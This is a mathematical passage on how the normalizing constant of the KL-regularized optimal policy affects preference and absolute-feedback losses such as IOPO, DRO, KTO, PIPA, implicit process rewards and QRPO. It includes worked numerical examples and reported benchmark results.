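A comparison can include two prompts and still cancel both normalizers exactly, if each prompt appears equally often on both sides. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *IOPO*, use this design to train models on instructions with many constraints. They take two instructions, x₁ and x₂, that differ slightly in their constraints, with correct responses y₁ and y₂. The loss compares the matched group, (x₁,y₁) and (x₂,y₂), with the mismatched group, (x₁,y₂) and (x₂,y₁). Adding the rewards in each group gives V(x₁) + V(x₂) on both sides, so the soft values cancel and the margin is

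r̂(x₁,y₁) + r̂(x₂,y₂) − r̂(x₁,y₂) − r̂(x₂,y₁).

As a numerical check, we can swap the rewards of B and C on the second prompt, so that C is best on the first prompt and B is best on the second. The second normalizer becomes 2.3. The log-ratio rewards sum to 0.744 + 0.553 = 1.297 for the matched group and 0.051 − 0.140 = −0.089 for the mismatched group. The difference is 1.386, the same as with the original rewards.

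Zhang and colleagues describe IOPO as learning preferences over both inputs and outputs. Algebraically, these are two ways of grouping the same four terms. Grouping them by instruction gives the sum of two ordinary DPO margins, while grouping them by response gives the sum of two cross-prompt margins whose leftover terms have opposite signs. In the example, the cross-prompt margins are 0.884 for C and 0.502 for B, while the true reward gaps are both 0.693. The errors of 0.191 and −0.191 cancel only because IOPO adds the margins before applying the logistic function.

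An ablation separates the two groupings. The output-only version compares two responses to one instruction, so its normalizers cancel. The input-only version compares one response under two instructions and drops the leftover term. Averaged over the eight scores that Zhang and colleagues report, the results were:

| Model | DPO | Input-only | Output-only | IOPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B | 63.9 | 64.6 | 65.2 | 66.7 |
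| Llama-3.1-8B | 69.5 | 70.7 | 70.6 | 72.0 |

The input-only version is 0.6 points behind the output-only version with Qwen and 0.1 points ahead with Llama, so dropping the normalizers did little visible harm here. The instructions in each pair are nearly identical, which should keep their soft values close. The data also include both directions of each comparison, so the errors in a pair have opposite signs. The output-only version uses the same kind of loss as ordinary DPO but beats it by more than a point on both models, which suggests that closely matched instructions account for a good part of IOPO's gain.

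## Why absolute and unpaired feedback keeps the normalizer

People who rate a chatbot's answer usually see only that answer, which they mark with a thumbs-up, a thumbs-down, or a score. Such feedback is cheaper and more plentiful than comparisons. But a loss that uses one response's reward has no second reward to subtract, so V(x) stays in the loss.

### One response and its leftover term

The reward of a single response is r̂(x,y) + β log Z(x), and a loss on it fails the constant-shift test unless it ignores the reward altogether. A developer who drops β log Z(x) is asking for a policy with r̂ = r, which means

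π(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x,y)/β).

In the running example, this formula gives probabilities of 0.5, 0.6 and 0.8 for A, B and C. They sum to 1.9, which is Z, so no policy can assign them.

Training then produces a compromise. Suppose the responses in the data come from the reference policy and the loss is the squared error (r − r̂)². The policy with the lowest average loss is (0.344, 0.329, 0.327), with a loss of 0.338, while the optimal policy (0.263, 0.316, 0.421) has a loss of 0.412. The compromise also distorts the reward gaps between responses. The log-ratio rewards of C and A differ by 0.868 instead of 1.386.

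### The zero point of an absolute score

An absolute score contains information that comparisons don't. To label a response good or bad, a labeler needs a threshold. Suppose the threshold is a reward of zero, and a response is labeled good with probability σ(r). Then A, B and C are labeled good 50%, 67% and 80% of the time. Using the optimal policy's log-ratio rewards in place of r gives 34%, 51% and 68%. If every reward rises by 5, each response is labeled good more than 99% of the time, but the comparison probabilities and the optimal policy stay the same.

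The log-ratio reward is zero when training leaves a response's probability unchanged, which happens when r(x,y) = V(x). A positive log-ratio reward therefore means that r(x,y) is above V(x), a threshold that depends on the prompt, the reference policy and β. Users have no reason to judge responses against this threshold. For the easy question in the previous section, which the reference model answers correctly 99% of the time, a correct answer has a reward of 1 and the threshold is 0.999.

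### Learning V(x) with a second network

The most direct remedy is to treat V(x) as something to learn. Richemond, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Offline Regularised Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models Alignment*, proposed direct reward optimization (DRO), with the loss

½ [ r(x,y) − V(x) − r̂(x,y) ]²,

averaged over single scored responses. One network supplies the policy in r̂, and another predicts V(x) from the prompt. Training adjusts both at once, and nothing in the loss forces the second network's output to equal β log Z(x).

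The policy's probabilities must sum to 1, and this determines the normalizer, as it does in REBEL. With zero loss, the probabilities in the example are 0.5, 0.6 and 0.8 divided by a common number, so that number must be 1.9. Richemond and colleagues prove that the optimal policy and the true soft value are the only solution, provided that the data cover every response the reference policy can give.

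Real data fall far short of that condition. With one response per prompt, setting V(x) = r − r̂ makes the loss zero for any policy. The value network has to predict V(x) from what it has learned on other prompts, so DRO depends on soft values being predictable from the text of the prompt.

How much an error in V(x) matters depends on where the responses came from. Let μ(y|x) be the probability of a response in the data, and let V^π(x) be the average of r − r̂ over those responses. With V held fixed, Richemond and colleagues bound the error in the trained policy's log-probabilities by

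(2/β) max_y | (V^π(x) − V(x)) (1 − π(y|x)/μ(y|x)) |.

The bound is zero if V is correct. It is also zero for any V if the data come from the policy being trained, because a constant then has no average effect on the gradient. Reinforcement learning on fresh responses can therefore ignore V(x), or subtract it only to reduce noise, but leaving it out when training on a fixed dataset biases the result.

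An appendix to the DRO paper discusses the cancellation in pairwise methods but gets one sign wrong. It writes the reward as r̂(x,y) − V(x), while the paper's own formula for the optimal policy gives r̂(x,y) + V(x). In the example, the correct sign gives rewards of 1.386 for C and 0 for A, and the appendix's sign gives 0.102 and −1.284. The difference between C and A is 1.386 either way, so the error doesn't affect pairwise comparisons. In a loss on single responses, using V(x) with the wrong sign would shift every reward by 2V(x), which is 1.284 in the example.

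Richemond and colleagues trained T5 models on the scored responses in UltraFeedback and compared DRO with KTO, the best-known method for good/bad labels. A PaLM 2 model judged the outputs. DRO won 63.4% of direct comparisons with the 770-million-parameter T5 model and 57.5% with the 3-billion-parameter one. They tried three penalty strengths for KTO and kept the best, but used a default for DRO. However, DRO had the advantage of training on the numerical scores, while KTO saw only whether each score was above the average of its batch.

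A separate test measured the effect of V(x) more directly. After shorter training runs, DRO beat its starting model 76.6% of the time, while a version with a single value for the whole batch did so 72.1% of the time. Letting V vary by prompt therefore raised the win rate by about 4.5 points. Having the policy network also predict the value lowered the win rate much more, to between 55.5% and 57.6%.

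### KTO and its reference point

KTO takes its form from prospect theory, in which Kahneman and Tversky described how people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, apply the idea to responses that labelers have marked good or bad. With equal weights on the two kinds, the loss for one response is

1 − σ(r̂(x,y) − βz₀) if it is good,

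1 − σ(βz₀ − r̂(x,y)) if it is bad,

where the reference point z₀ is KL(π_θ ‖ π_ref) for the prompt. Training treats z₀ as a constant when it computes gradients.

This choice of reference point removes the normalizer exactly, even though the loss looks at one response. Suppose labelers judge a response against the average reward of the policy's answers to the same prompt. V(x) is part of the response's reward and also part of the average, so

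r(x,y) − E_π[r(x,y′)] = r̂(x,y) − E_π[r̂(x,y′)] = r̂(x,y) − β KL(π ‖ π_ref),

for the optimal policy π. The last step uses the definition of the KL divergence as the policy's average log-ratio. In the example, the optimal policy's mean reward is 0.803 and its KL divergence is 0.161. C's reward exceeds the mean by 1.386 − 0.803 = 0.583, and its log-ratio reward exceeds the KL term by 0.744 − 0.161 = 0.583. Adding a constant to every reward moves the mean by the same amount, so the constant-shift test holds.

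Computing z₀ exactly would require sampling the policy's answers to every prompt during training. Ethayarajh and colleagues instead estimate it by pairing each prompt in a batch with a response to a different prompt and averaging the log-ratios of these mismatched pairs. They replace a negative average with zero and use the result for every example in the batch. They acknowledge that the estimate is biased but defend the bias on psychological grounds, arguing that people overweight outputs they have recently seen.

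However, a response to another prompt is not a sample of the policy's answers to this one. If training has made such unrelated text less probable, the average is negative and the estimate is zero. The bar for the original reward then returns to V(x).

Sharing one reference point across prompts has a cost even if the estimate is otherwise perfect. If labelers judge every answer against the policy's average reward over many prompts, the correct margin is

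r̂(x,y) − (average of β KL) + V(x) − (average of V).

The shared KL term leaves out the last two terms. The two prompts from the previous section have soft values of 0.642 and 1.194. Response B has the same reward under both, 0.338 below the overall mean, so its margin should be −0.338 for each prompt. With the KL terms alone, the margins are −0.062 and −0.614. The errors are +0.276 and −0.276, each half the difference between the soft values in size.

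Richemond and colleagues describe KTO as assuming that Z is constant across a batch. This is accurate if labelers apply one standard to all prompts. If they instead judge each response relative to its prompt, V(x) has already canceled, and the shared reference point is wrong only by the difference between that prompt's KL term and the average, which is 0.047 in the example. Distinguishing the two cases using KTO's own data requires several labels per prompt. Later uses of KTO explicitly adopt the wider average. For example, *ToolRec* (2026), which trains a model to recommend queries, defines the reference point as the expected KL divergence over the whole dataset.

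### Why KTO tolerates a wrong reference point

An error in z₀ does less damage to KTO than an error in V(x) does to a squared loss. Let u = r̂(x,y) − βz₀, and suppose a response gets good labels a share p of the time. Its average loss is

p − (2p − 1)σ(u).

Training pushes u up if most labels are good and down if most are bad, whatever the reference point z₀ is. The reference point affects only the size of the update, which is proportional to σ(u)σ(−u). This weight is 0.25 at u = 0 and 0.007 at u = 5. An error of 0.28 in z₀ therefore has little effect, but a large error can shrink an example's update to almost nothing.

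The same formula shows that KTO does not estimate the reward. The loss has no finite target for u, so whether labelers liked a response 60% or 95% of the time affects only how strongly the loss pushes u. Ethayarajh and colleagues prove that with two responses and conflicting labels, the best KTO policy always gives the one that the majority prefers. They count this as protection against noise, but it also departs from π*, which would leave some probability on the other response.

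They also prove that equivalent rewards, which give the same comparison probabilities, can give different distributions of human values. The value of a response here is σ(r − reference point), and their proof shifts the reward while keeping the reference point fixed. In the example, C's value is σ(0.583), or 0.64, and adding 5 to the rewards raises it to 0.996.

If the reference point is the policy's mean reward at that prompt, though, it also rises by 5, and C's value stays at 0.64. The theorem holds for people with a fixed standard, but not for the reference point that KTO's derivation assumes. Ethayarajh and colleagues offer the theorem as part of the reason KTO's lead over DPO was wider with human judges than with GPT-4. It cannot be the whole reason, because KTO also trains on log-ratio rewards, which are identical for equivalent rewards. The shift could affect KTO's training only through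 the labels, and the labels in those experiments came from comparisons.

The experiments themselves are strong. Ethayarajh and colleagues split each preference pair into one good and one bad example and trained models of 1 to 30 billion parameters. KTO matched or exceeded DPO throughout. When they trained Zephyr-β-SFT, a 7-billion-parameter model, on UltraFeedback, the scores were:

| Training method | GSM8K | BIG-Bench Hard | MMLU |
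|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 40.0 | 44.1 | 58.2 |
| KTO | 53.5 | 52.6 | 58.6 |
| KTO, one response per prompt | 50.0 | 49.9 | 58.0 |
| KTO, reference point fixed at zero | 49.5 | 49.0 | 58.5 |

Fixing the reference point at zero lowered KTO's scores on the first two tests by about four points, but that version still beat DPO on both. Most of KTO's advantage there must come from something else, such as the shape of its loss. With Mistral-7B, human judges preferred KTO's responses to the dataset's 72.9% of the time, compared with 62.1% for DPO's. With Llama-7B, KTO also outperformed DPO on lopsided data, where the researchers had discarded up to 90% of the good examples and reweighted the rest.

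A reference point can help even when it doesn't correct for the normalizer. *Aligning Diffusion Language Models via Unpaired Preference Optimization* (Jindal, Sang and colleagues, 2026) adapts KTO to models that refine many words in parallel, for which exact log-ratios are impractical to compute. The method subtracts the batch's average estimated log-ratio as a baseline. This raised win rates against the starting model by 5 to 9 points compared with using no baseline, for example from 60.6% to 65.9%. The average is the same for every prompt in the batch, so it cannot correct for differences in V(x). Jindal and colleagues attribute the gain to less noisy gradients and to scores that stay where the logistic function is steep.

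### The share of good responses as a zero point

Bayes' rule gives the missing term a more concrete meaning. The odds that a response is good equal the ratio of its probability among good responses to its probability among bad ones, multiplied by the odds of a good label at that prompt. Wang, Li and Liu (2025), in *PIPA*, identify the trained policy with the distribution of good responses and the reference policy with that of bad ones. Taking logarithms gives

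log-odds(good | x,y) = log[π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)] + log-odds(good | x).

If β = 1 and a response gets a good label with probability σ(r), the left side is the reward and the last term is V(x). In the example, the odds of a good label at the prompt are 1.9 to 1, a probability of 65.5%. Multiplying the ratios 0.526, 1.053 and 2.105 by 1.9 gives odds of 1, 2 and 4, which match the earlier probabilities of 50%, 67% and 80%.

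Wang and colleagues show that KTO fits this scheme with the prompt's log-odds set to −z₀. Because z₀ is a KL divergence, it is never negative, so this in effect assumes that at most half of any prompt's labels are good. At the optimal policy in the example, the assumed share of good labels would be 46%. Their own method adds a small output head that learns this share. The PIPA-N variant keeps the interpretation above, while PIPA-M treats the reference policy as a mixture of good and bad responses, so the probability of a good label is the learned share times π/π_ref.

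They trained two 7-billion-parameter models on unpaired solutions to mathematics problems:

| Test and model | KTO | PIPA-M | PIPA-N |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, DeepSeek | 76.04 | 79.08 | 80.97 |
| GSM8K, Qwen | 64.44 | 74.75 | 74.22 |
| MATH, DeepSeek | 46.72 | 51.04 | 52.22 |
| MATH, Qwen | 47.08 | 52.78 | 52.00 |

The methods also differ in their loss functions, so the table does not isolate the effect of the learned share. Fixing the share at one half tests this more directly. In a version with labels on each step, doing so lowered PIPA-M's scores from 78.24 to 73.54 on GSM8K and from 51.82 to 47.92 on MATH. However, the head makes a new prediction at every token, so part of the drop may come from losing its predictions within a solution.

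Treating the reference policy as a model of bad responses is also doubtful, since the reference in these experiments was fine-tuned on correct solutions. Training a more faithful prior on incorrect solutions did not improve the results.

Higuchi and Suzuki (2025) also use the mixture in *Direct Density Ratio Optimization*, but assume that the share of good responses is the same constant t for every prompt. Their method, DDRO, estimates the ratio of the bad distribution to the good one and uses it to recover the good distribution. They prove that with enough data DDRO converges to the distribution of good responses, without assuming any model of human choice. This target differs from π*. In the example, good responses sampled from the reference policy would be A, B and C in proportions of 0.410, 0.328 and 0.262.

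The constant t is DDRO's zero point, and the proof depends on it. In the earlier example, the reference model answers the easy question correctly 99% of the time and the hard one 1% of the time. If t = 0.5, matching the true ratio requires π = π_ref/t for correct answers, so their total probability would have to be 1.98 on the easy question and 0.02 on the hard one. The 1.98 is impossible for the same reason as the earlier sum of 1.9, because probabilities cannot sum to more than 1.

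Higuchi and Suzuki report that DDRO matched or beat KTO on many benchmarks, so the assumption does not necessarily prevent good results. *Relative Density Ratio Optimization for Stable and Statistically Consistent Model Alignment* (2026) describes a separate problem, which is that if good and bad responses hardly overlap, DDRO's ratio can grow without limit and make training unstable. The paper replaces it with a relative ratio that stays bounded.

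### Anchors that set the soft value to zero

Another group of losses defines the reward as the log-ratio and fits it to absolute labels. This definition is valid, but log-ratio rewards always have V(x) = 0, so it also fixes the reward's zero point on every prompt.

The anchor terms in mDPO and similar image-language methods push the preferred response's log-ratio reward above zero, which requires training to raise the response's probability. A log-ratio reward of zero corresponds to an original reward of V(x). Any preferred response whose original reward is below V(x) should therefore lose probability under π*, but the anchor opposes that decrease.

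Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2025), in *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur*, set out several losses of this kind side by side. APO-Zero uses −σ(r̂) for the preferred response and σ(r̂) for the rejected one, so zero is the dividing line. Cal-DPO adds squared penalties to a DPO-style loss, with targets of 1/2 and −1/2 for the two log-ratio rewards. The midpoint of every pair is then supposed to be zero, even if both responses are excellent. NCA uses

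−log σ(r̂(x,y_w)) − ½ log σ(−r̂(x,y_w)) − ½ log σ(−r̂(x,y_l)).

If a response wins a share p of its comparisons, this loss is lowest when its log-ratio reward is ln(2p), so a response that wins half the time should keep its reference probability.

These targets can be compatible with a proper policy if labelers have judged only a few responses. Suppose they compare only A and C and prefer C 80% of the time. NCA's targets are ln 0.4 for A and ln 1.6 for C, which differ by ln 4, the log-odds of an 80% win rate. The resulting policy gives A a probability of 0.20 and C 0.32, and B, which no one judged, gets the remaining 0.48. DPO would leave the total probability of A and C open, and NCA fixes it only by treating a 50% win rate as no change in probability. If labelers compare all three pairs equally often, no unjudged response is left to take the remainder. The targets then require probabilities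 of 0.267 for A, 0.3 for B and 0.293 for C, which sum to 0.86 instead of 1.

The table compares the zero points of the main losses in the running example. Each zero point is the threshold a response must exceed to count as good, calculated at the optimal policy. The batch-mean row assumes that the batch consists of responses to this prompt from the reference policy.

| Loss | Bar for the log-ratio reward | Bar for the original reward |
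|---|---|---|
| APO-Zero | 0 | 0.642, the soft value |
| KTO, exact reference point | 0.161 | 0.803, the policy's mean reward |
| KTO-style loss with a batch mean | −0.157 | 0.485, the mean reward in the data |
| PIPA-N, correct share of good labels | −0.642 | 0, the labelers' own bar |

Gorbatovski and colleagues tuned these methods under a common procedure on Llama, Mistral and Qwen models. Whether the loss was pairwise or scored each response separately affected quality more than the choice of score did, and after tuning no method clearly beat DPO. The gap between pairwise and single-response losses appeared mainly on tasks of intermediate difficulty. They trace it to biases specific to each prompt, which a pairwise loss subtracts and a single-response loss has to fit. V(x) is one such bias, though their results do not show how much of the gap it explains.

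### Implicit process rewards

Process reward models score each step of a solution, which normally takes expensive step-by-step labels. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels*, obtain step scores from labels on final answers alone. They define the reward of a complete solution as its log-ratio and fit it with the cross-entropy loss

−ℓ log σ(r̂(x,y)) − (1 − ℓ) log(1 − σ(r̂(x,y))),

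where ℓ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The score of a step is the part of the log-ratio that its tokens contribute.

They prove that the log-ratio accumulated up to step t equals

β log E[exp(r̂(x,y)/β)],

where the average runs over the reference model's completions of the partial solution. This is the soft value of the state reached at step t. Before the first step, the accumulated log-ratio is zero and the average covers all solutions, so the formula becomes V(x) = 0. Every problem, easy or hard, starts with the same value.

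That limits how high the scores of correct solutions can go. If the reference model solves a problem a share p of the time, the log-ratio rewards of its correct solutions cannot average more than β ln(1/p), because their total probability cannot exceed 1. With the β = 0.05 that Yuan and colleagues used, the limit for a problem solved half the time is 0.035, and the predicted chance of correctness for a fresh correct solution averages at most 51%. The model can push the scores of wrong solutions down without limit. σ(r̂) is therefore a poor estimate of the probability that a solution is correct, but it can still rank solutions to the same problem.

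The main experiment tested ranking. The reward models chose the best of up to 64 solutions to each MATH problem, and V(x) does not affect that choice. Average accuracy was 50.4% for models trained with the DPO loss, 49.4% with NCA, 48.4% with cross-entropy and 45.7% with KTO. Balancing the correct and incorrect solutions within each problem raised the cross-entropy result to 49.0%, while balancing them only over the whole dataset lowered it to 47.8%. One would expect this pattern if the forced zero point matters, since equal numbers of good and bad labels give each prompt log-odds of zero. But the differences are small, and balancing also discards data.

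A good reward model of this kind can be a poor policy. When Yuan and colleagues had the trained models solve problems directly, the cross-entropy model scored 28.6% on MATH500, down from 45.2% before training. The DPO-trained model fell further, to 25.8%, and the KTO model rose to 46.6%, so the zero point is not the cause of the drop, or at least not the only one.

PRIME, a 2025 method, uses implicit rewards in reinforcement learning. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey with later additions, describes how the reward model keeps training with cross-entropy on the outcomes of fresh solutions. PRIME then subtracts the average reward of the other solutions to the same prompt from each solution's rewards. This removes any offset that the solutions share, so the forced zero point does little harm to the policy update.

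*AgentRM* (2025) comes closest to the naive fit at the start of this section. It trains the log-ratio by squared error to match an agent's rate of progress on a task, using 16 trajectories per task. Progress is never negative, so every exp(r/β) is at least 1, and their average under the reference model exceeds 1 if any trajectory makes progress. The log-ratio then cannot match the targets on all trajectories, although the fitted scores may still rank the trajectories correctly.

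In *Unleashing Implicit Rewards*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2026) object that labels on complete solutions barely constrain the scores of individual steps, because many ways of dividing the total score among tokens fit the labels equally well. They train their model, IPVRM, by applying the final label to every partial solution. Training pushes the log-ratio per token above a margin m for successful solutions and below −m for failed ones. With Qwen3-0.6B, this raised the average score for locating errors on ProcessBench from 25.4 to 39.1, and best-of-N accuracy from 26.3% to 28.1%.

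In an idealized case without the margin, Gao and colleagues interpret the score as the chance of eventual success. The zero point is a problem for this interpretation too. On an easy problem, success is likely after almost any first token, but the first-token probabilities sum to 1, so the log-ratio cannot be positive for all of them.

### When one prompt has several scored responses

Absolute feedback keeps the normalizer when each response is scored in isolation. If two responses to the same prompt have scores, subtracting one from the other cancels V(x), as in REBEL's regression on reward differences. Richemond and colleagues derive the same cancellation from DRO. If V(x) takes its best value for the current policy, their loss becomes half the variance of r − r̂ among responses to one prompt, which doesn't change when a constant is added to every response. Since a single response has no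 variance, they also tried computing it over a batch of different prompts. This improved on the starting model but did worse than DRO with a value network, as one would expect when the soft values of the prompts differ.

Good/bad labels can also be turned into comparisons. *Towards a theory of inference-time alignment with unknown rewards* (2026) does this to study when good responses can be learned. A good response beats a bad one, and two responses with the same label yield no comparison. In the running example, C is good and A is bad 40% of the time, and the reverse happens 10% of the time. C therefore wins 80% of the pairs with different labels, which is exactly the Bradley–Terry probability.

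The other half of the pairs have matching labels, and discarding them removes the information about the common level. Both responses are good in 40% of pairs and both are bad in 10%, which shows that this prompt tends to get acceptable answers. If every reward rises by 5, C still wins 80% of the usable comparisons, but only 0.8% of pairs are usable. A developer who wants only the policy loses data but no necessary information, because the common level does not affect π*. But deciding whether an answer is good enough to show a user requires that level, which no number of comparisons can supply.

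Many datasets have only one label per prompt, so subtraction cannot cancel the normalizer. *Semi-Supervised Preference Optimization with Limited Feedback* (2025) combines a small set of comparisons with a larger unpaired set that it labels automatically. Other methods estimate V(x) from sampled responses, or replace rewards with quantiles so that V(x) is known in advance.

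## Estimating the normalizer, or choosing a reward that makes it known

Developers can estimate Z(x) by sampling responses, or change the reward so that Z(x) has a simple formula. These are alternatives to learning V(x), as DRO does, or replacing it with a reference point, as KTO does. How well sampling works depends mostly on how often the reference policy produces responses with very high rewards.

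### The normalizer as an average

In the definition of Z(x), the reference probabilities act as weights that sum to 1, so the normalizer is an average:

Z(x) = E[exp(r(x,y)/β)], where y comes from π_ref.

Matrenok, Moalla and Gulcehre (2025), in *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization*, point out that this average depends only on the distribution of rewards. In the running example, we can compute Z = 1.9 from how often the reference policy earns each of the three rewards, without knowing what the responses are or how many there are.

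The Monte Carlo estimate draws n responses from the reference policy and averages exp(r/β). The astronomical number of possible responses no longer matters, but the spread of exp(r/β) does. Squaring exp(r/β) has the same effect as halving β, so the relative variance of one draw, meaning its variance divided by Z², is

Z(x) at β/2, divided by the square of Z(x) at β, minus 1.

In the example, Z is 1.9 at β = 1 and 4.9 at β = 0.5, so the relative variance of a single draw at β = 1 is 4.9/1.9² − 1 ≈ 0.357. An average of 100 draws is typically off by about 6%.

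### Why rare high rewards dominate

Reward models give continuous scores, and a few responses usually score far above the rest. Suppose the rewards of reference responses follow a standard normal distribution. Then Z = exp(1/(2β²)), V = 1/(2β), and the relative variance of one draw is exp(1/β²) − 1.

| β | Soft value V | Relative variance of one draw |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 1.72 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 53.6 |
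| 0.2 | 2.5 | 7.2 × 10¹⁰ |
| 0.1 | 5 | 2.7 × 10⁴³ |

Multiplying the normal density by exp(r/β) moves its center from 0 to 1/β. At β = 0.1, half of Z therefore comes from responses with rewards above 10, which the reference policy produces about once in 10²³ draws. A realistic sample contains none of them, so its estimate is far too low. The estimate of V averages about 1.3 with ten draws and about 3.5 with a million, while the true value is 5. The error matters because V is the reward a response must exceed to gain probability. About 10% of reference responses exceed 1.3, but only three in ten million exceed 5.

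Matrenok and colleagues estimate that about 10⁴⁰ samples are needed to estimate Z when β = 0.1. Their appendix defines the signal-to-noise ratio as the mean of the estimate divided by its standard deviation, which equals √n / √(exp(1/β²) − 1). This ratio reaches 1 when n is about e¹⁰⁰, or 2.7 × 10⁴³, so the published figure is too low by a factor of about 2,700. With 10⁴⁰ samples, the ratio would be only 0.02. Even a ratio of 1 is a lenient standard, because the noise is then as large as Z itself.

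The variance also exaggerates the difficulty, because responses with rewards near 20 dominate it, and these contribute almost nothing to Z. Block and Shetty (2026), in *Partition Function Estimation under Bounded f-Divergence*, give a sharper measure. They define coverage, Cov_M, as the probability that a response from the optimal policy is at least M times as likely under π* as under π_ref. Integrated coverage adds this up over all thresholds from 0 to M:

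ICov_M = ∫₀ᴹ Cov_t dt.

If M is large enough that ICov_M/M is at most ε, then M/ε reference samples, up to a constant factor, are enough to estimate Z to within a relative error of ε. The estimator splits the samples into groups, averages each group and takes the median of the averages. Block and Shetty also construct cases in which no estimator succeeds with fewer samples, so the general guarantee cannot be improved, although particular rewards may need fewer.

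For the normal rewards at β = 0.1 and an error of 10%, this rule requires between 10²⁹ and 10³² samples, depending on the constants, while the variance formula requires about 3 × 10⁴⁵. The better analysis lowers the number of samples by more than ten orders of magnitude, but it is still too large to be practical.

Block and Shetty also give bounds for developers who know only how far π* is from π_ref by some standard measure:

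| What has a known limit | Samples for a relative error of ε |
|---|---|
| The ratio π*/π_ref for every response | On the order of 1/ε² |
| The chi-squared divergence, χ² | On the order of χ²/ε² |
| The KL divergence only | On the order of exp(c × KL/ε)/ε, for a constant c |
| The total variation distance only | No finite number is sure to be enough |

The chi-squared divergence in this table is the relative variance of one draw. The penalty in RLHF limits a KL divergence, so by itself it gives only the exponential guarantee. In the normal example, KL(π* ‖ π_ref) is 1/(2β²), or 50 at β = 0.1.

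Sampling a response from π* is easier than estimating its normalizer, Z. If the ratio π*/π_ref is bounded by a constant, an algorithm needs on the order of log(1/ε) reference draws to select a response whose distribution is within ε of π*. For ε = 0.01, ignoring constants, that is about 5 draws, while estimating Z to the same precision takes 10,000. Estimating Z takes more because it requires enough draws to measure how common good responses are, not just enough to include some.

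### Replacing rewards with quantiles

If the distribution of rewards were known, Z would follow from a formula. Assuming that it is normal would be risky, because Z depends on the far tail, where the assumption is hardest to check. QRPO, the method of Matrenok and colleagues, instead changes the reward so that its distribution is known by construction. It replaces r(x,y) with the share of reference responses that score no higher:

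R_q(x,y) = P(r(x,y′) ≤ r(x,y)), where y′ comes from π_ref.

If the rewards are continuous, 30% of reference responses fall in the lowest 30%, and the same holds for every other percentage. The quantile reward is therefore uniform between 0 and 1, and its normalizer is

Z_q = ∫₀¹ exp(t/β) dt = β(exp(1/β) − 1).

This number is the same for every prompt and every reference policy. QRPO can then fit single responses with the loss

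[ R_q(x,y) − β log Z_q − r̂(x,y) ]²,

which has the same form as DRO's loss but needs no value network. At β = 0.1, Z_q is 2,202.5 and β log Z_q is 0.770, so only responses above the 77th percentile should gain probability. The threshold rises to 0.954 at β = 0.01 and 0.993 at β = 0.001. Even the best response cannot gain without limit. At β = 0.1 its probability rises by a factor of exp(10)/2,202.5, or 10, and for small β the limit is about 1/β.

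Estimating the quantile still requires sampling. For a response whose true quantile is q, the standard error with n reference samples is √(q(1 − q)/n). With ten samples this is at most 0.16, which is tolerable for a reward that runs from 0 to 1.

The quantile transform removes most of the difficulty by cutting off the tail, even without the exact formula for Z_q. At β = 0.1, a Monte Carlo estimate of Z_q would have a relative variance of 4.0 per draw, so 400 draws would give a standard error of 10%.

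### What the quantile transform discards

Cutting off the tail changes the training problem. With the original normal rewards and β = 0.1, the optimal policy's average reward is 10 standard deviations above the reference average, and its KL divergence from the reference is 50. With quantile rewards at the same β, the optimal policy's average response is at the 90th percentile, and the KL divergence is 1.30. Matrenok and colleagues describe this policy as an approximation to best-of-N sampling with N = 1/β + 1, which here means that a model writes 11 responses and keeps the highest-scoring one.

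Quantiles also discard the sizes of reward gaps. In the running example, A, B and C have quantiles of 0.5, 0.8 and 1, and would still have them if C's reward were 100 instead of ln 4. Adding 5 to every reward also leaves the quantiles unchanged, so QRPO passes the constant-shift test. QRPO accepts a score for a single response but uses it to learn how that response compares with others to the same prompt, much as IPO uses a response's win rate. Even when every reference response to a prompt is bad, the top 23% still gain probability at β = 0.1.

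The example also shows why the rewards must be close to continuous. At β = 1, the uniform formula gives Z_q = 1.718, but averaging exp(R_q) over the three responses gives 2.036. Using the formula would produce probabilities of 0.480, 0.389 and 0.316, which sum to 1.185. The correct normalizer gives 0.405, 0.328 and 0.267, compared with 0.263, 0.316 and 0.421 under the original rewards. For rewards with fewer than about ten possible values, Matrenok and colleagues recommend estimating the frequency of each value and computing the average directly.

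A developer can restore some of the reward distribution's lost shape by applying a function f to the quantile. The normalizer is then ∫₀¹ exp(f(t)/β) dt. The inverse of the normal cumulative distribution function turns uniform quantiles into normally distributed rewards, whose normalizer is exactly exp(1/(2β²)). But the quantiles must still be estimated, and a response that beats all ten reference samples has an estimated quantile of 1, which this function converts into an infinite reward. In preliminary tests, the milder choice f(t) = log t performed slightly worse than the plain quantile.

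### Results for QRPO

Matrenok and colleagues trained 225 models with each of four methods, using an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model. All four methods learned from the same reward model, whose scores the researchers converted to preferences for DPO and SimPO. These are the length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2:

| Model and dataset | DPO | SimPO | REBEL | QRPO |
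|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, Magpie-Air | 47.7 | 49.2 | 46.3 | 50.6 |
| Llama, UltraFeedback | 39.4 | 47.0 | 39.5 | 49.8 |
| Mistral, Magpie-Air | 42.1 | 44.0 | 40.7 | 44.4 |
| Mistral, UltraFeedback | 38.8 | 38.8 | 31.5 | 38.8 |

QRPO leads or ties throughout, but never beats SimPO by more than three points. It needed only one reference sample per prompt on Magpie-Air and three on UltraFeedback. With one sample, the estimated quantile can only be 0 or 1, so the "absolute" reward is in effect the result of a single comparison. More samples helped steadily when the training responses came from the reference model, but helped little when a stronger model had written them, because most of those responses already scored near the top of the reference distribution.

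On LeetCode programming problems, the reward was the share of test cases that a program passed. The starting model averaged 20.9%. QRPO raised this to 32.7%, compared with 30.2% for DPO, 26.1% for REBEL and 22.3% for SimPO. QRPO's lead of 2.5 points over DPO is not large given the reported uncertainty of 1.0 point for QRPO and 1.4 for DPO. Matrenok and colleagues attribute the lead to the information that other methods lose by training on relative signals. But lost information can't be the whole explanation, because REBEL uses the size of the difference between two pass rates, which DPO discards, and still scored four points below DPO.

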